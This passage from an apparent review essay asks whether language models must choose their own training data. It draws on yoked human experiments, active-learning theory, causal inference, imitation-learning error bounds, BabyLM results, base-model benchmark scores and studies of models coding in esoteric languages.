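Human learners in yoked experiments usually do much better than the passive networks, but researchers want to know whether choosing gives them an extra advantage. Sobel and Kushnir (2006), whose work Gureckis and Markant describe, showed adults four coloured lights on a screen, wired so that turning on one might turn on others. Some participants chose which lights to switch and tried to work out the wiring. Others watched a recording of those choices or repeated them. Those who chose learned the wiring best. Repeating the same switches didn't produce the same benefit, so pressing buttons can't explain the advantage.

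Category learning gives similar results. In *Category Learning Through Active Sampling*, Markant and Gureckis (2010) let some people pick the items whose category they wanted to know, while others saw random items. The pickers learned faster, apparently because they skipped items they could already classify. A yoked partner should share this benefit, since it comes from better data, but may not get the whole advantage of choosing. Suppose one person suspects that size determines the category and asks about objects that differ only in size. A partner who suspects colour sees the same objects and learns nothing about colour. In *Is it better to select or to receive?*, Markant and Gureckis (2014) argue that this fit between the data and the learner's own hypothesis explains much of the advantage of choosing, and that general motivation is not the main reason. In their experiment, the differences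 between choosing and receiving also depended on the structure of the categories. MacDonald and Frank (2016) replicated the advantage.

Evidence about memory is more divided. According to *Active navigation enhances children's spatial but not episodic memory* (2026), yoked studies consistently find that adults recognise objects better after controlling how they studied them, and some find the same in children from the age of five. Ruggeri's review *Active Learning* (2026) also reports benefits across the lifespan and suggests several causes, including better-coordinated attention. But the navigation study found that active navigation improved children's spatial memory but not their memory of events.

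Tani, Olson and Newcombe (2025), in *The Limits of Agency*, found no benefit from choosing. Children aged four to seven watched short cartoons and either chose which of two endings to see or saw an ending chosen for them. A surprise test about a week later showed no significant difference in what they remembered. A second experiment put each child through both conditions and got the same result. A statistical comparison favoured the hypothesis of no effect, which is stronger evidence than failing to find an effect. Choosing an ending may do little for memory because the choice doesn't fill a gap in what the child knows.

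Even where active learners have an advantage, it can be small. In *The influence of sense of agency on learning structured regularities* (2026), people learned sequences that followed the rules of an artificial grammar. The active group was more accurate than the passive group, but the difference accounted for only about 2% of the variation in accuracy and did not grow significantly over eight blocks of practice.

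Choosing can also impair learning. In *Word learning from a tablet app* (2020), some toddlers tapped the objects they wanted to hear named, while each yoked toddler heard the names that another child of the same age had picked. The yoked toddlers, who only watched, learned the words better. Gureckis and Markant describe a similar problem in a program that learned to recognise handwritten digits by generating new characters and asking a person what they were. It soon concentrated on shapes halfway between a 3 and an 8, and the person's inconsistent answers impaired its learning.

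Learners can sometimes infer more from examples a teacher picks than from the same examples picked themselves. Suppose a bucket holds 20 balls, 5 of them red, and a teacher who knows what "dax" means picks out four red ones and calls each a dax. If the word meant any ball and the teacher picked at random, the probability of getting four red ones would be 5/20 × 4/19 × 3/18 × 2/17, or 1 in 969. The child can reasonably conclude that only red balls are daxes. If the child picks the same four balls and hears the same word, the child's own choice explains why they are all red. In a 2007 experiment that Gureckis and Markant recount, Xu and Tenenbaum found that children reason along these lines, applying a new word more narrowly when a teacher had picked the examples.

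Together, the human studies support a mild version of the efficiency claim. People often learn somewhat faster when they choose their data, mainly if choosing lets them test their own ideas. But people who only watch also learn, so the studies don't support the learning claim.

### How much applies to next-token prediction

The collapse of the passive networks threatens the argument from language models less than it seems to, because those networks failed at playing, and pretraining doesn't teach a model by having it play. In the version without bootstrapping, the passive network had to predict the rewards that followed the recorded actions, and Ostrovski and colleagues report that it did this well. Its prediction error on the active network's play fell while its own play collapsed. So even in the experiment most favourable to active sampling, a passively trained network could predict well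 on the kind of data it was trained on.

Next-token prediction also corrects some errors that the game networks could not. When a recorded player goes left, the target says nothing directly about the value of going right. When a document continues with one token, training lowers the probability of all the others. In a standard language model the push on the score of token j is proportional to

yⱼ − pⱼ

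where pⱼ is the probability the model gave that token, and yⱼ is 1 for the token that occurred and 0 for the rest. If the model gives "moon" a probability of 0.4 after "The kettle is on the" and the text has "stove", the score for "moon" gets a downward push in proportion to 0.4. Among the wrong tokens, the one that the model overrates most gets the biggest correction. The model doesn't have to write "moon" and see what happens.

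An additional test by Ostrovski and colleagues supports this explanation. They trained the passive network to copy the active network's estimates for every action, including those the active network hadn't taken. The passive network still chose none of its data, but each example now included information about the alternatives. The gap shrank greatly and closed in some games, but it remained in others, so fuller information is not always enough.

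However, when a token doesn't occur, a language model learns that people didn't write it there, not what would have happened if someone had acted on it. If a corpus describes one way of making a compound and never mentions a second, a model can learn that chemists don't write about the second without learning whether it works. A person who asks the model to compare the two is asking for the value of an untried action. The model may then be in the same position as the passive network at the junction, unless it can work out the answer from other things it has read.

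Another part of the problem does carry over once the model starts to write. A game player's moves determine which situations it meets, so a small error can lead to one its training data rarely covered. Similarly, a language model's output becomes part of its input, so a strange early sentence affects everything it writes afterwards. Theorists have derived bounds on how fast such errors can build up in imitation learning.

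The human results suggest a different disadvantage of passive training. A fixed corpus doesn't adapt to what the model has yet to learn, so the model may need many more examples, like the yoked partner who suspects that colour matters but gets a run of examples about size. The other handicaps of yoked people, such as distraction or not being ready for the next item, have no obvious equivalent in pretraining, so the size of the human effect is a poor guide to how much less data a language model would need if it chose its own.

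The passive network also clarifies what a student can learn from someone else's laboratory notebook. The network had a complete record of actions and results, but the record was inadequate because the agent that produced it had nearly always done the same thing. A student would learn more from a notebook full of abandoned methods and failed attempts, even without being able to run any new experiments.

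## What a learner that cannot choose its data can and cannot learn

For several simple settings, theorists have worked out what a learner loses by not choosing its data. Some results show that a passive learner can reach the same goal as an active one but needs more data or more computation. Others show that no amount of data of a certain kind would be enough. The learning claim requires a result of the second kind whose assumptions hold for a text corpus.

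### What choosing saves

Suppose engineers want to find the temperature above which a material cracks, and the possible temperatures are scaled from 0 to 1. An engineer who can choose which temperatures to test tries 0.5 first. If the sample cracks, the cut-off lies below 0.5, so the next test is at 0.25. Each test halves the remaining range, so ten tests narrow it to 1/1,024 of the scale.

An engineer whose samples are tested at random temperatures knows only that the cut-off lies between the hottest sample that held and the coolest one that cracked. After n tests that gap is about 2/n wide on average, so narrowing it to 0.001 takes on the order of 1,000 tests. *Interactive Machine Learning* (2025) explains that a passive learner needs about 1/ε labelled examples to reach an error of ε on this problem, while a learner that chooses its examples needs about log(1/ε). To reach an error of one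 in a million, the passive learner needs roughly a million examples and the other needs roughly 20.

*Activized Learning* (2011) shows how to get this saving with any passive method for the cut-off problem. The learner takes m unlabelled points, uses the halving trick to find where the label changes, fills in the other labels, and gives the whole set to the passive method. This takes log₂(m) + 1 labels, or 11 for 1,024 points, but the learner still needs all 1,024 points.

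A small change to the problem can eliminate the exponential saving. Suppose the material cracks only within a narrow band of temperatures, 0.001 wide. A test outside the band gives almost no information about where the band is, so even an engineer who chooses tests carefully may need hundreds just to land one inside it.

*Minimax Analysis of Active Learning* (2014) gives a general condition under which choosing the data clearly reduces the number of labels needed, provided the labels contain no errors. A quantity s must be much smaller than d/ε, where d (the VC dimension) measures how flexible the set of candidate rules is. s is the size of the largest set of points for which some rule has, for each point, an alternative that disagrees with it at that point and at no other point in the set. For a single cut-off, d is 1 and s is 2, since moving the cut-off slightly can change only the nearest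 point on one side or the other. At ε = 0.001, d/ε is 1,000, so choosing helps enormously. For narrow bands, s is infinite, because the rule "it never cracks" has an alternative for every point, with a tiny band around that point alone, and testing one point cannot rule out the alternatives for the others.

Even slight noise in the labels breaks simple halving, according to *Active Learning: Problem Settings and Recent Developments* (2020), because one wrong answer can permanently send the search into the wrong half. More careful methods still reduce the number of labels needed, but the reduction is typically not exponential when none of the learner's candidate rules fits the data exactly.

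Dana Angluin's work on automata shows that choosing data can save computation too. A finite automaton is a machine with a fixed number of states that reads a string one symbol at a time and then accepts or rejects it. A two-state automaton can check whether a string has an even number of 1s. Angluin proved in 1987 that a learner can identify any finite automaton exactly if it can ask whether the automaton accepts a particular string, and can also propose a complete guess and receive a counterexample, a string on which the guess is wrong. The time this takes grows only polynomially with the number of states and the length of the counterexamples. A passive learner that receives random labelled strings may soon have enough information to approximate the automaton well. But Michael Kearns and Leslie Valiant proved that no efficient algorithm can always use that information to find a good approximation,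 if certain problems in cryptography are as hard as they are thought to be.

Some of an active learner's advantage comes from what its teacher already knows. If a lock opens for only one string of 20 binary digits, a learner that can only try strings might need more than a million attempts. If the learner can instead propose "this lock never opens" and ask for a counterexample, the answer is the combination, which the teacher must already know. *Search Improves Label for Active Learning* (2016) reports the same effect for intervals on a line, where asking for counterexamples can be exponentially more powerful than asking for labels.

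All of these results concern how much data a learner needs, and their assumptions fit a text corpus poorly. They mostly count labels, but in pretraining the label is the next token, which is already in the document. Authors contradict one another, so no simple rule fits everything they write. Much of what a model learns from text is also a collection of largely unrelated facts. If 1,000 unrelated facts turn up at random and equally often, a passive reader needs about 7,500 draws on average to see every fact at least once, while a reader who can ask for each fact needs 1,000. That reduction is useful, and it grows if some facts are rare, but it is much smaller than the reduction from 1,000 tests to 10.

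### A child's words and a model's

Children learn their language from roughly 100 million words or fewer. The Instella model described earlier trained on 7.1 trillion tokens before its later stages, about 70,000 times as many. The child's freedom to point, ask and experiment might explain this difference, but the comparison doesn't test that.

The BabyLM Challenge, an annual competition that began in 2023, helps to test that idea. Entrants in its main tracks train language models on at most 100 million or 10 million words, usually without interaction. One common test uses pairs of sentences such as "The keys are on the table" and "The keys is on the table". The model passes if it gives the grammatical sentence a higher probability. *Findings of the BabyLM Challenge* (2025), on the first competition, concludes that the best scores on this test came close to human ones and reflected real grammatical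 generalisations, though no model reached human level overall. *Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge* (Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues, 2025) reports that, by the third competition, some models trained on 100 million words did about as well on the same test as a Llama model with 70 billion parameters.

Passive learners don't need trillions of words to learn most of English grammar, but they do seem to need far more than 100 million for other things. In the third competition, scores on a test of everyday world knowledge stayed close to the 50% that guessing would give. Charpentier and colleagues also found that models trained on this little data could not reliably learn a task from examples in a prompt. They cite earlier work in which the mechanism for this appeared only after 2.5 to 5 billion tokens.

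Even the grammar result overstates how well the models learn from the input a child gets. *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax* (Bazin, Barberousse and Yvon, 2026) points out that most of these models are trained on their corpus several times. Ten passes through 100 million words make a billion words of exposure, while a child hears each sentence once. The corpora also contain much writing that no toddler hears, such as encyclopedia articles. Only about 19% of the data used by one winning entry was transcribed speech.

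In 2025 the organisers added an interaction track, in which a larger teacher model could respond to what the student model wrote. The student could receive at most 100 million words from outside and write at most 100 million of its own. In the organisers' example, the student was GPT-2 Small, an old and simple design, and the teacher was a Llama model with 8 billion parameters. In each of 20 rounds, the student continued passages from the corpus, and the teacher rewrote the continuations to improve their grammar, coherence and relevance. The student then trained on the corrected passages and learned to prefer the teacher's versions to its own. In the winning entry, the student wrote endings to stories, the teacher scored them for coherence, readability and creativity, and reinforcement learning trained the student to get higher scores.

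| Model | Teacher responds to its output? | Language tasks | Human-likeness | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small, ordinary training | No | 55.4 | 17.1 | 36.2 |
| GPT-2 Small, with corrections | Yes | 54.1 | 20.4 | 37.3 |
| Winner of the interaction track | Yes | 54.4 | 20.8 | 37.6 |
| GPT-BERT, the version with the best average | No | 62.7 | 24.2 | 43.5 |

The first two rows are the fairest comparison because they share the same network design. Corrections raised the average by about one point. Scores for human-likeness (which covers things like predicting how long people take to read a word) rose, while scores on language tasks fell slightly. GPT-BERT, which learns to fill in hidden words as well as to predict the next one, scored about seven points higher than plain GPT-2 without any interaction. Charpentier and colleagues concluded that interaction was not yet as effective as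 pretraining on natural text. Gul, Cotterell and colleagues (2026) explain in *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual* that the organisers dropped the separate track for 2026, partly for lack of entries and partly because no interactive entry had beaten those in the 100-million-word track. Entrants could still use interaction in the main tracks, within the same word limits.

The students in these entries had little choice. A student's writing determined which corrections it got, so it was sampling actively, but it didn't pick the passages and couldn't ask questions. On the other hand, its teacher had learned from vastly more text than any parent has read, which should have favoured interaction, but it still made little difference.

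Adapting the data to the learner looks a little more promising. Bazin and colleagues report that arranging texts from simple to complex by hand gave no consistent benefit across the competitions, but letting the model's own state guide the order or the exercises had substantial effects. In one 2025 winning entry, the training program, rather than the model, chose which words to hide, and it more often hid those the model found hard to predict. The entry scored 58.3 on language tasks after training on 10 million words, against 57.3 for the best of the organisers' models.

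Choosing their own data may therefore explain some of the gap between children and models, but nobody has shown that it explains much. A yoked experiment with two identical small models would be a better test, because children and models differ in many other ways.

### What observation leaves open

The strongest formal case against passive learning concerns cause and effect. For example, a machine might have two warning lights, X and Y, that are each on half the time and agree 90% of the time. Both are then on 45% of the time, both are off 45%, and each is on alone 5%.

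Three different machines could make two lights, X and Y, match 90% of the time. In the first, X comes on at random and Y copies it with 90% reliability. In the second, Y comes on at random and X copies it with 90% reliability. In the third, a hidden signal comes on at random and both lights copy it, each with about 94.7% reliability. All three produce the same frequencies, but they respond differently when somebody forces a light on.

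| Probability | X drives Y | Y drives X | Hidden signal drives both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Y is on when X happens to be on | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Y is on when somebody forces X on | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| X is on when somebody forces Y on | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.5 |

An observer who records the lights a trillion times will know the frequencies very precisely and still won't know which machine it is. The observer would probably find out whether X drives Y by forcing X on ten times. Y coming on in nine of those ten trials would be about 40 times as likely if X drives Y as if it doesn't.

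Pearl (2018), in *Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution*, sorts causal questions into three levels. The first is association, or what we can infer about one thing from seeing another, such as that a customer who buys toothpaste is more likely to buy floss. The second is intervention, such as what would happen to sales if the shop doubled its price. Pearl writes this as P(y | do(x)), where "do" marks the intervention. The third is counterfactual, or what would have happened in a particular case, such as whether a headache would have gone away without the aspirin. Answering a question requires information from its own level or a higher one. Since most machine learning fits patterns in observed data, Pearl places it on the first level and argues that no amount of such data can enable it to answer second-level questions. Bareinboim, Correa and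 colleagues (2020), in *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference*, formalized the hierarchy and showed that in almost every causal system, in a technical sense of "almost", data from a lower level are not enough to answer some higher-level questions.

This limits what it is possible to learn from a type of data, whatever the type of learner. Like Mitchell's argument, it shows that somebody has to force the lights on, but not that the learner must do it, so it doesn't support the learning claim.

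Observed data can also answer questions about interventions if the learner already knows enough about the causes. Suppose half of all patients are severely ill, and doctors give a drug to 80% of them but to only 20% of the mild cases. Severe patients recover 50% of the time with the drug and 30% without it. Mild cases recover 90% of the time with it and 80% without. Overall, 58% of those who took the drug recover, against 70% of those who didn't, so the drug looks harmful. If severity is the only thing that affects both treatment and recovery, the effect of giving everybody the drug is

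P(y | do(x)) = Σ_z P(y | x, z) P(z)

where z is severity. This comes to 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.70, compared with 0.55 if nobody took it. The drug works, and no experiment was necessary to find out. But the assumption about severity had to come from somewhere, and in this example the data can't confirm it. Lampinen and colleagues add that in a few cases observations do identify the causal structure.

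Pearl's argument assumes that the data contain only observations, but a text corpus also contains reports of what happened when people intervened. His limit applies more directly to something a corpus can't contain: what will follow when the model itself writes a word that a person would have written for a reason.

### Why small errors grow

The bounds on how fast errors build up come from research on imitators, which learn from records of an expert's behaviour and then act alone. For example, a learner driver who has only watched a perfect driver has never seen how to get back from the edge of the road. A language model that writes is in the same position, with human authors as the experts.

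*A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) gives the standard bound. Suppose the imitator makes a mistake with probability ε in the situations the expert meets, and the task lasts T steps. At each step the imitator has a chance ε of leaving the familiar path, and in the worst case it gets every later step wrong, which can mean up to T wrong steps. Over the whole task, the expected number of extra wrong steps can therefore reach about T²ε. For 100 steps and an error rate of 0.001, that is 10.

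Their remedy, DAgger, lets the learner act during training. The learner drives, the expert records what it would have done in each situation the learner reaches, and the learner retrains on all the data so far. If the learner's error rate in the situations it reaches falls to ε, the bound falls to uTε, where u is the most that one mistake can add to the total loss if the expert takes over afterwards. If u is 1, the bound is 0.1. When mistakes are irrecoverable, u can be as large as T and the advantage disappears.

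The quadratic bound can be roughly right for predicting sequences. Ross and colleagues cite an example by Kääriäinen whose formula fits a predictor that should always repeat the last symbol but slips once in a thousand times. The predictor makes an average of 0.1 mistakes in 100 steps if it always sees the correct previous symbol. When it sees its own output instead, one slip makes all the following symbols wrong until another slip undoes it, and the formula gives 4.7 expected mistakes over the same 100 steps.

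*Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) shows that passive imitation is often much better than older analysis suggested. The paper studies imitators trained with the logarithmic loss, which language models also use. Let n be the number of recorded performances, T the number of steps in each, and C the logarithm of the number of policies the learner is choosing among, where a policy is a rule for what to do in each situation. Leaving out constants, the older analysis showed that a passive imitator falls short of the expert by at most T²C/n. For an expert that always does the same thing in the same situation, the paper lowers this bound to TC/n. If C/n is 0.001 and T is 100, the older bound for a passive learner is 10 and the new one is 0.1.

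The improvement comes from considering whole sequences instead of single steps. The imitator and the expert follow the same path until they first disagree, so the chance that the imitator ever departs from what the expert would do is the same whichever of them is in control. Logarithmic penalties add up to a score for the whole sequence, so training with them directly reduces that chance. Foster and colleagues show that, with these penalties, the chance of ever leaving the path need not grow with the path's length. This is consistent with the result of Ross and colleagues, who assume only an error rate per step.

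They also proved that, without further assumptions about the policies, no interactive method can do better in every case, even when mistakes are easy to recover from. In their tests on a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, longer tasks didn't make the imitator significantly worse.

Language models trained on text satisfy some of the assumptions. They use the logarithmic loss, and using the same weights at every position keeps C from growing with the length of the text. But authors are not deterministic, since two people who begin a letter with the same sentence will finish it differently. For experts that vary like this, Foster and colleagues show that the number of recordings needed can again grow with T². The same lower bound applies to interactive learners, so choosing the data wouldn't generally help.

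The analysis also assumes that the learner can represent the expert exactly. This was true by design in the experiments, where expert and imitator were networks of the same shape. Human authors don't match the learner in this way, and under one natural measure of the mismatch, its effect again multiplies with the length of the task. The experiment closest to language hints at this. Networks had to close a series of open brackets in the right order, and imitators did worse as the sequences got longer. Foster and colleagues attribute this to longer sequences requiring a more complex expert.

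In special cases, interaction can still greatly reduce the data a learner needs. Suppose there are two possible experts, and a sign in a side room says which one the learner is watching. Neither expert ever visits the room, so the recordings never show the sign. A passive imitator must slowly infer the answer from the expert's behaviour, while a learner that explores can read the sign. DAgger, which relies on corrections from an expert, doesn't help either because it doesn't explore to gather information. Foster and colleagues call their version of this example somewhat contrived, but it shows that active sampling can beat both passive imitation and correction by an expert. The advantage is still only in the amount of data needed, since the passive imitator's expected loss also shrinks as the recordings accumulate.

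### Mistaking one's own output for evidence

A worse problem arises when the expert acts on information that the records leave out. In *Shaking the foundations*, Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues (2021) give the example of two boxes, one containing a prize and the other a frog. An expert who knows which box holds the prize always opens that one. A model trained on records that omit this knowledge correctly learns that the prize is in whichever box the expert opens.

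Now the model has to choose a box itself. It has no information about where the prize is, so it picks a box at random and then predicts with certainty that the prize is inside, though the true probability is 0.5. The expert's choice was evidence about the prize because the expert knew where it was and chose accordingly. The model's choice isn't based on that knowledge, but it looks the same in the sequence. In Pearl's notation, the model computes P(prize | box) when the correct quantity is P(prize | do(box)). Ortega and colleagues call this error a self-delusion.

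Ortega and colleagues also show how the mistake can keep a model repeating a bad choice. In another game, the best of five levers pays out 75% of the time and the others 25%. In the model of the game, the expert pulls the best lever 60% of the time and each of the others 10% of the time. If an imitator treats its own pull of lever 3 as if the expert had made it, the odds that lever 3 is best, relative to any other lever, go up by a factor of 0.6/0.1 = 6. If the lever then pays nothing, the odds should fall to a third of that, so pulling a lever and losing doubles the odds in its favour. In one run they print, the imitator pulled lever 3 in 19 rounds out of 20 and won only five times, although lever 1 was the best. In all three of their runs where the imitator learned only from the payouts and did not treat its own pulls as evidence, it ended up mostly pulling the best lever.

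The same can happen in text. *Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models* (Douglas, Karwowski and colleagues, 2024) describes a model that lacks the information to identify a research paper's author and outputs "Maxwell" as a guess. In human writing, a name in that position usually means that the writer knew who the author was. A model trained on human writing therefore treats the name in its context as evidence and continues as if Maxwell had written the paper, even though its own guess adds no information about the world.

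A bigger model or more text of the same sort won't remove the problem, because the model's predictions about human authors are already correct. The problem therefore limits what the model can learn at all, at least from records that leave out what the expert knew. The limit need not be severe, and Ortega and colleagues expect the effect to be negligible where the context reveals most of what the expert was acting on. Hidden knowledge explains little of a proof that states every premise, but much of a bare assertion about who wrote a paper. Much of a text corpus was clearly written by people who knew things the text leaves out, so this result applies more directly than the others here to a base model that writes.

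Douglas and colleagues identify a related failure that can occur without hidden facts. In their example, a player chooses a diamond or a heart three times. Three diamonds always win, starting with a heart wins half the time whatever follows, and anything else loses. Among random players, only a quarter of those who start with a diamond win, because the rest choose a heart later. When a model trained on their games is asked to play like a winner, it therefore starts with a diamond only a third of the time, even though it would then play the remaining two cards perfectly. The model is too cautious because its first choice reflects how badly the random players played later, not how well it would play itself.

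If the model plays many games and retrains on the results, it learns how players like itself do after a diamond. After one round of retraining, it starts with a diamond half the time when it plays like a winner. After a second round it does so two-thirds of the time, and after a third, four-fifths. Douglas and colleagues prove that repeated retraining removes both failures in the limit, and they confirmed the improvement with small networks on simple games. The retraining works because the games return real results. Ortega and colleagues warn that if a model's writing goes back into its corpus with nothing to show whether it was right, training on it will only confirm the model's delusions.

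## What models trained only on fixed data can do

The theorems do not rule out a passive learner becoming capable, but the argument from language models needs examples. The most direct evidence comes from base models that developers tested before any reinforcement learning.

### Scores before post-training

OpenAI's GPT-3, the best-known base model of 2020, could usually add three-digit numbers but mostly failed with five-digit ones. Recent base models do far better. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the technical report on two open models from the Chinese company DeepSeek, gives scores from before and after post-training. The larger model, V4-Pro, was pretrained on 33 trillion tokens. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) gives base-model scores for a successor pretrained on 45 trillion tokens of text and images, and *No Second Run* (2026) gives them for a much smaller model, 801-30B-A3B.

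| Test (% correct, base models) | What it contains | V4-Pro | V4.1-Flash | 801-30B-A3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | School arithmetic in words | 92.6 | 93.0 | 92.8 |
| MATH | Competition mathematics | 64.5 | 61.1 | – |
| HumanEval | Short Python functions to write | 76.8 | 79.4 | 78.8 |
| MMLU-Pro | Multiple-choice questions on academic subjects | 73.5 | 74.1 | 68.4 |
| SimpleQA-Verified | Short factual questions | 55.2 | 42.3 | – |

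These tests are public, so some of the questions may have been in the training data. *EsoLang-Bench* (Sharma and Chopra, 2026) cites earlier findings that some models scored up to 8% better on GSM8K than on a fresh set of similar problems, and that reordering the answer options can lower scores on MMLU, the predecessor of MMLU-Pro, by up to 13%. Even if their scores fell by that much, these base models would still be well above GPT-3. DeepSeek also measured how well its base models predicted internal documents and private code. The newest model did best there too, so leaked test questions don't explain all of its progress.

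DeepSeek's report also helps to separate what pretraining contributed from what came later.

| Test (% correct) | Model | Base | Post-trained, no extended reasoning | Post-trained, maximum reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | V4-Flash | 68.3 | 83.0 | 86.2 |
| MMLU-Pro | V4-Pro | 73.5 | 82.9 | 87.5 |
| SimpleQA-Verified | V4-Flash | 30.1 | 23.1 | 34.1 |
| SimpleQA-Verified | V4-Pro | 55.2 | 45.0 | 57.9 |

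The comparison is rough, because the base models' prompts included solved examples (five for MMLU-Pro and 25 for SimpleQA-Verified) and DeepSeek prompted the finished models differently. Still, post-training added at most a few points on the factual questions, so the models must have learned nearly all of those facts in pretraining. The gains on MMLU-Pro, which also requires reasoning, were much bigger.

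Base models look weakest on hard scientific reasoning. GPQA Diamond consists of graduate-level science questions with four options each, so guessing would score 25%. In the *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026), five small base models score between 28.8% and 41.4%. The post-trained V4-Pro scores 72.9% without extended reasoning and 90.1% with maximum reasoning. V4-Pro is also far larger than those five models, so the difference can't be due to post-training alone.

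DeepSeek added material on the work of software agents during midtraining, so the training data for its V4 base models, from 2026, included a good deal about how to act. The models didn't select any of that data. A model that solves 93% of school arithmetic problems and writes working code for three out of four short programming tasks is capable by most ordinary standards, though not by the standard of a research scientist.

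### Learning from examples in the prompt

One would expect a predictor to learn facts and practised skills from a large corpus. In-context learning is more surprising. If a prompt reads "sea: mer, bread: pain, dog:", a base model will continue with "chien". It infers from two examples that the task is to translate into French, without any change to its weights. GPT-3 made this ability famous, although its developers had trained it only to predict the next token.

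Riechers, Bigelow and colleagues (2025), in *Next-token pretraining implies in-context learning*, argue that the ability is a predictable result of that training. Their explanation starts from the fact that a corpus mixes many sources, while a single document usually comes from just one. A recipe stays a recipe, and a French glossary stays a French glossary. A good predictor must therefore use the beginning of a document to work out what kind of document it is. In symbols, the ideal prediction is

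P(next | context) = Σₖ P(next | source k, context) × P(source k | context)

and the second factor changes as the context grows.

Suppose half the documents in a corpus record tosses of a coin that lands heads 90% of the time, and the other half record tosses of a coin that lands heads 10% of the time. Before the first toss of a new document, the best prediction for heads is 0.5. If the first toss is heads, the document probably comes from the first coin, and the best prediction for heads on the next toss rises to 0.82. After a second head it is 0.89. The average loss falls from 1 bit on the first toss to 0.68 on the second, and eventually approaches 0.47. To predict this corpus well, a model with fixed weights has to infer which coin it is from the earlier tosses in the document, because nothing else would lower its loss that far.

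Riechers and colleagues tested their theory by training networks on artificial data. The networks reproduced patterns seen in language models, including a sudden drop in loss when the network develops a mechanism that finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and predicts the token that followed it. *Genomic Next-Token Predictors are In-Context Learners* (2025) reports in-context learning in models trained on genomes rather than text.

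In-context learning is a problem for the use claim because a base model can adapt to a new task from one fixed prompt, without choosing any of the examples. But the analysis by Riechers and colleagues concentrates on the kinds of tasks found in the corpus and leaves open how far a model can go beyond them.

In *Introducing talkie*, Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) trained a model with 13 billion weights on 260 billion tokens of English text from before 1931, then tested whether models of this kind could write Python, which dates from 1991. The prompt included a few example Python functions, and each model got 100 attempts at every problem. The models solved some problems, and larger models solved more. In one case, the prompt included a function that encodes a message by shifting each letter five places along the alphabet, and the model had to write the decoder. It copied the encoder and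 changed a plus sign to a minus sign.

That edit suggests some grasp of what it means to undo an operation, but it is close to the limit of what these models can do. Levine and colleagues report that every correct solution was either a single line or a small change to an example, and that models trained on the modern web did much better. The model also knew about the United Nations, so some later text had got past the date filter. In-context learning can therefore take a base model somewhat beyond its corpus, but these experiments don't show it going far.

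### Unfamiliar programming languages

Critics take language models' failures on tasks outside their training data as evidence that the models mostly recall. Han, Pari and colleagues (2025) make the most developed version of this case in *General Reasoning Requires Learning to Reason from the Get-go*, later published as *Position: General Intelligence Requires Reward-Based Pretraining*. The later title is a form of the learning claim.

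Han and colleagues gave language models easy tasks in two obscure programming languages. Brainfuck has eight one-character commands that move along a row of memory cells and change their values. To print "hi", a program has to raise a cell to 104 (the code for "h"), print it, add one and print again. Befunge code is laid out on a grid and can run in any direction. The prompts included the full rules of the language and example programs.

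| Task (% correct) | Five models, including GPT-4o | o1 |
|---|---|---|
| Brainfuck: print a two-letter word, ten examples | 1–13 | 65 |
| Brainfuck: copy five characters | 0–9 | 95 |
| Brainfuck: sort five items | 0 | 1 |
| Befunge: print a two-letter word, ten examples | 72–100 | 93 |
| Befunge: Fibonacci numbers | 0–2 | 0 |
| Befunge: factorial | 0 | 0 |

The same tasks are easy in Python. Han and colleagues infer that the models' reasoning is tied to the forms in which they learned it. They blame next-token prediction, which lets a model lower its loss by exploiting surface patterns, and the corpus, which often gives results without the reasoning behind them. For example, a text may say that 2 × 5 = 10 without saying that this is 5 + 5. OpenAI's o1, which was trained with extensive reinforcement learning, did much better in Brainfuck. But Han and colleagues think reinforcement learning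 comes too late if it follows ordinary pretraining, because the model has already learned patterns that are hard to change. They propose starting with reinforcement learning instead, on artificial tasks with a small vocabulary.

Han and colleagues support this mainly with an experiment in Go on a small 9 × 9 board. One program learned from the start by playing for reward. Another first learned to imitate strong human players, then trained for reward with a penalty for straying from that imitation. The first program won 92% of games against the second when the penalty was strict and 66% when it was looser, so the penalty seems to account for much of the second program's disadvantage. Han and colleagues accept that without the penalty, and with unlimited training, the two programs could end up equally good. But they argue that language models usually need such a penalty, because without one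 the models may learn to produce gibberish that scores well.

Their experiment with a language model bears less directly on the conclusion. Starting from a small pretrained model, they compared reinforcement learning alone with imitation of question-and-answer pairs followed by reinforcement learning. The task was to pick vectors at right angles to a given one. Reinforcement learning alone raised accuracy on new questions from 89% to 93%, while the combination lowered it to 80%. This is evidence against training a model on bare answers, but not against pretraining, because both versions began with a pretrained model that already got 89%.

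Han and colleagues also use "passive" for text that leaves out the reasoning, which is different from a learner not choosing its data. If missing reasoning is the problem, adding worked solutions to a fixed corpus could help, even though the model would still be a passive learner.

Sharma and Chopra used newer models, including GPT-5.4, which makes the test harder for critics to dismiss as out of date. They gave the models 80 problems in each of five obscure programming languages. The best models solved all 80 in both Python and JavaScript, but no model solved more than 11.2% in the obscure languages, even with up to five rounds of feedback from running its program. Adding three solved examples to the prompt raised scores by less than one percentage point on average. All of these models had been through post-training, so their failures fit the prediction that later reinforcement learning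 doesn't fix the problem.

The best reply is a follow-up, *Frontier Coding Agents Use Metaprogramming to Adapt to Unfamiliar Programming Languages* (Sharma, Thorat and Chopra, 2026). It used the same problems in four of the languages, but let each model save files, run code without limit and submit up to three answers per problem. GPT-5.4 solved 99.7% of the problems. Its score in Brainfuck rose from at most 6.2% in the earlier tests to 98.8%.

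The strongest models often wrote a Python program to generate the Brainfuck instead of writing it directly. On one problem, Claude Opus 4.6 first wrote 1,884 characters of Brainfuck directly, which failed. It then wrote a generator whose 24,500-character output passed every test. The generator could name memory cells and reuse working parts, so the model no longer had to keep track of them itself. When Sharma and colleagues banned this method, GPT-5.4 solved 29 of the 80 Brainfuck problems and Opus 4.6 solved 27.

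GPT-5.4 had evidently learned algorithms in a form it could apply in a new language. In the earlier tests, it lacked a way to manage long, fragile programs and find its mistakes. A human programmer would also struggle to write Brainfuck without running it. The result is hard to reconcile with the idea that the usual order of training leaves a model stuck with reasoning that doesn't transfer.

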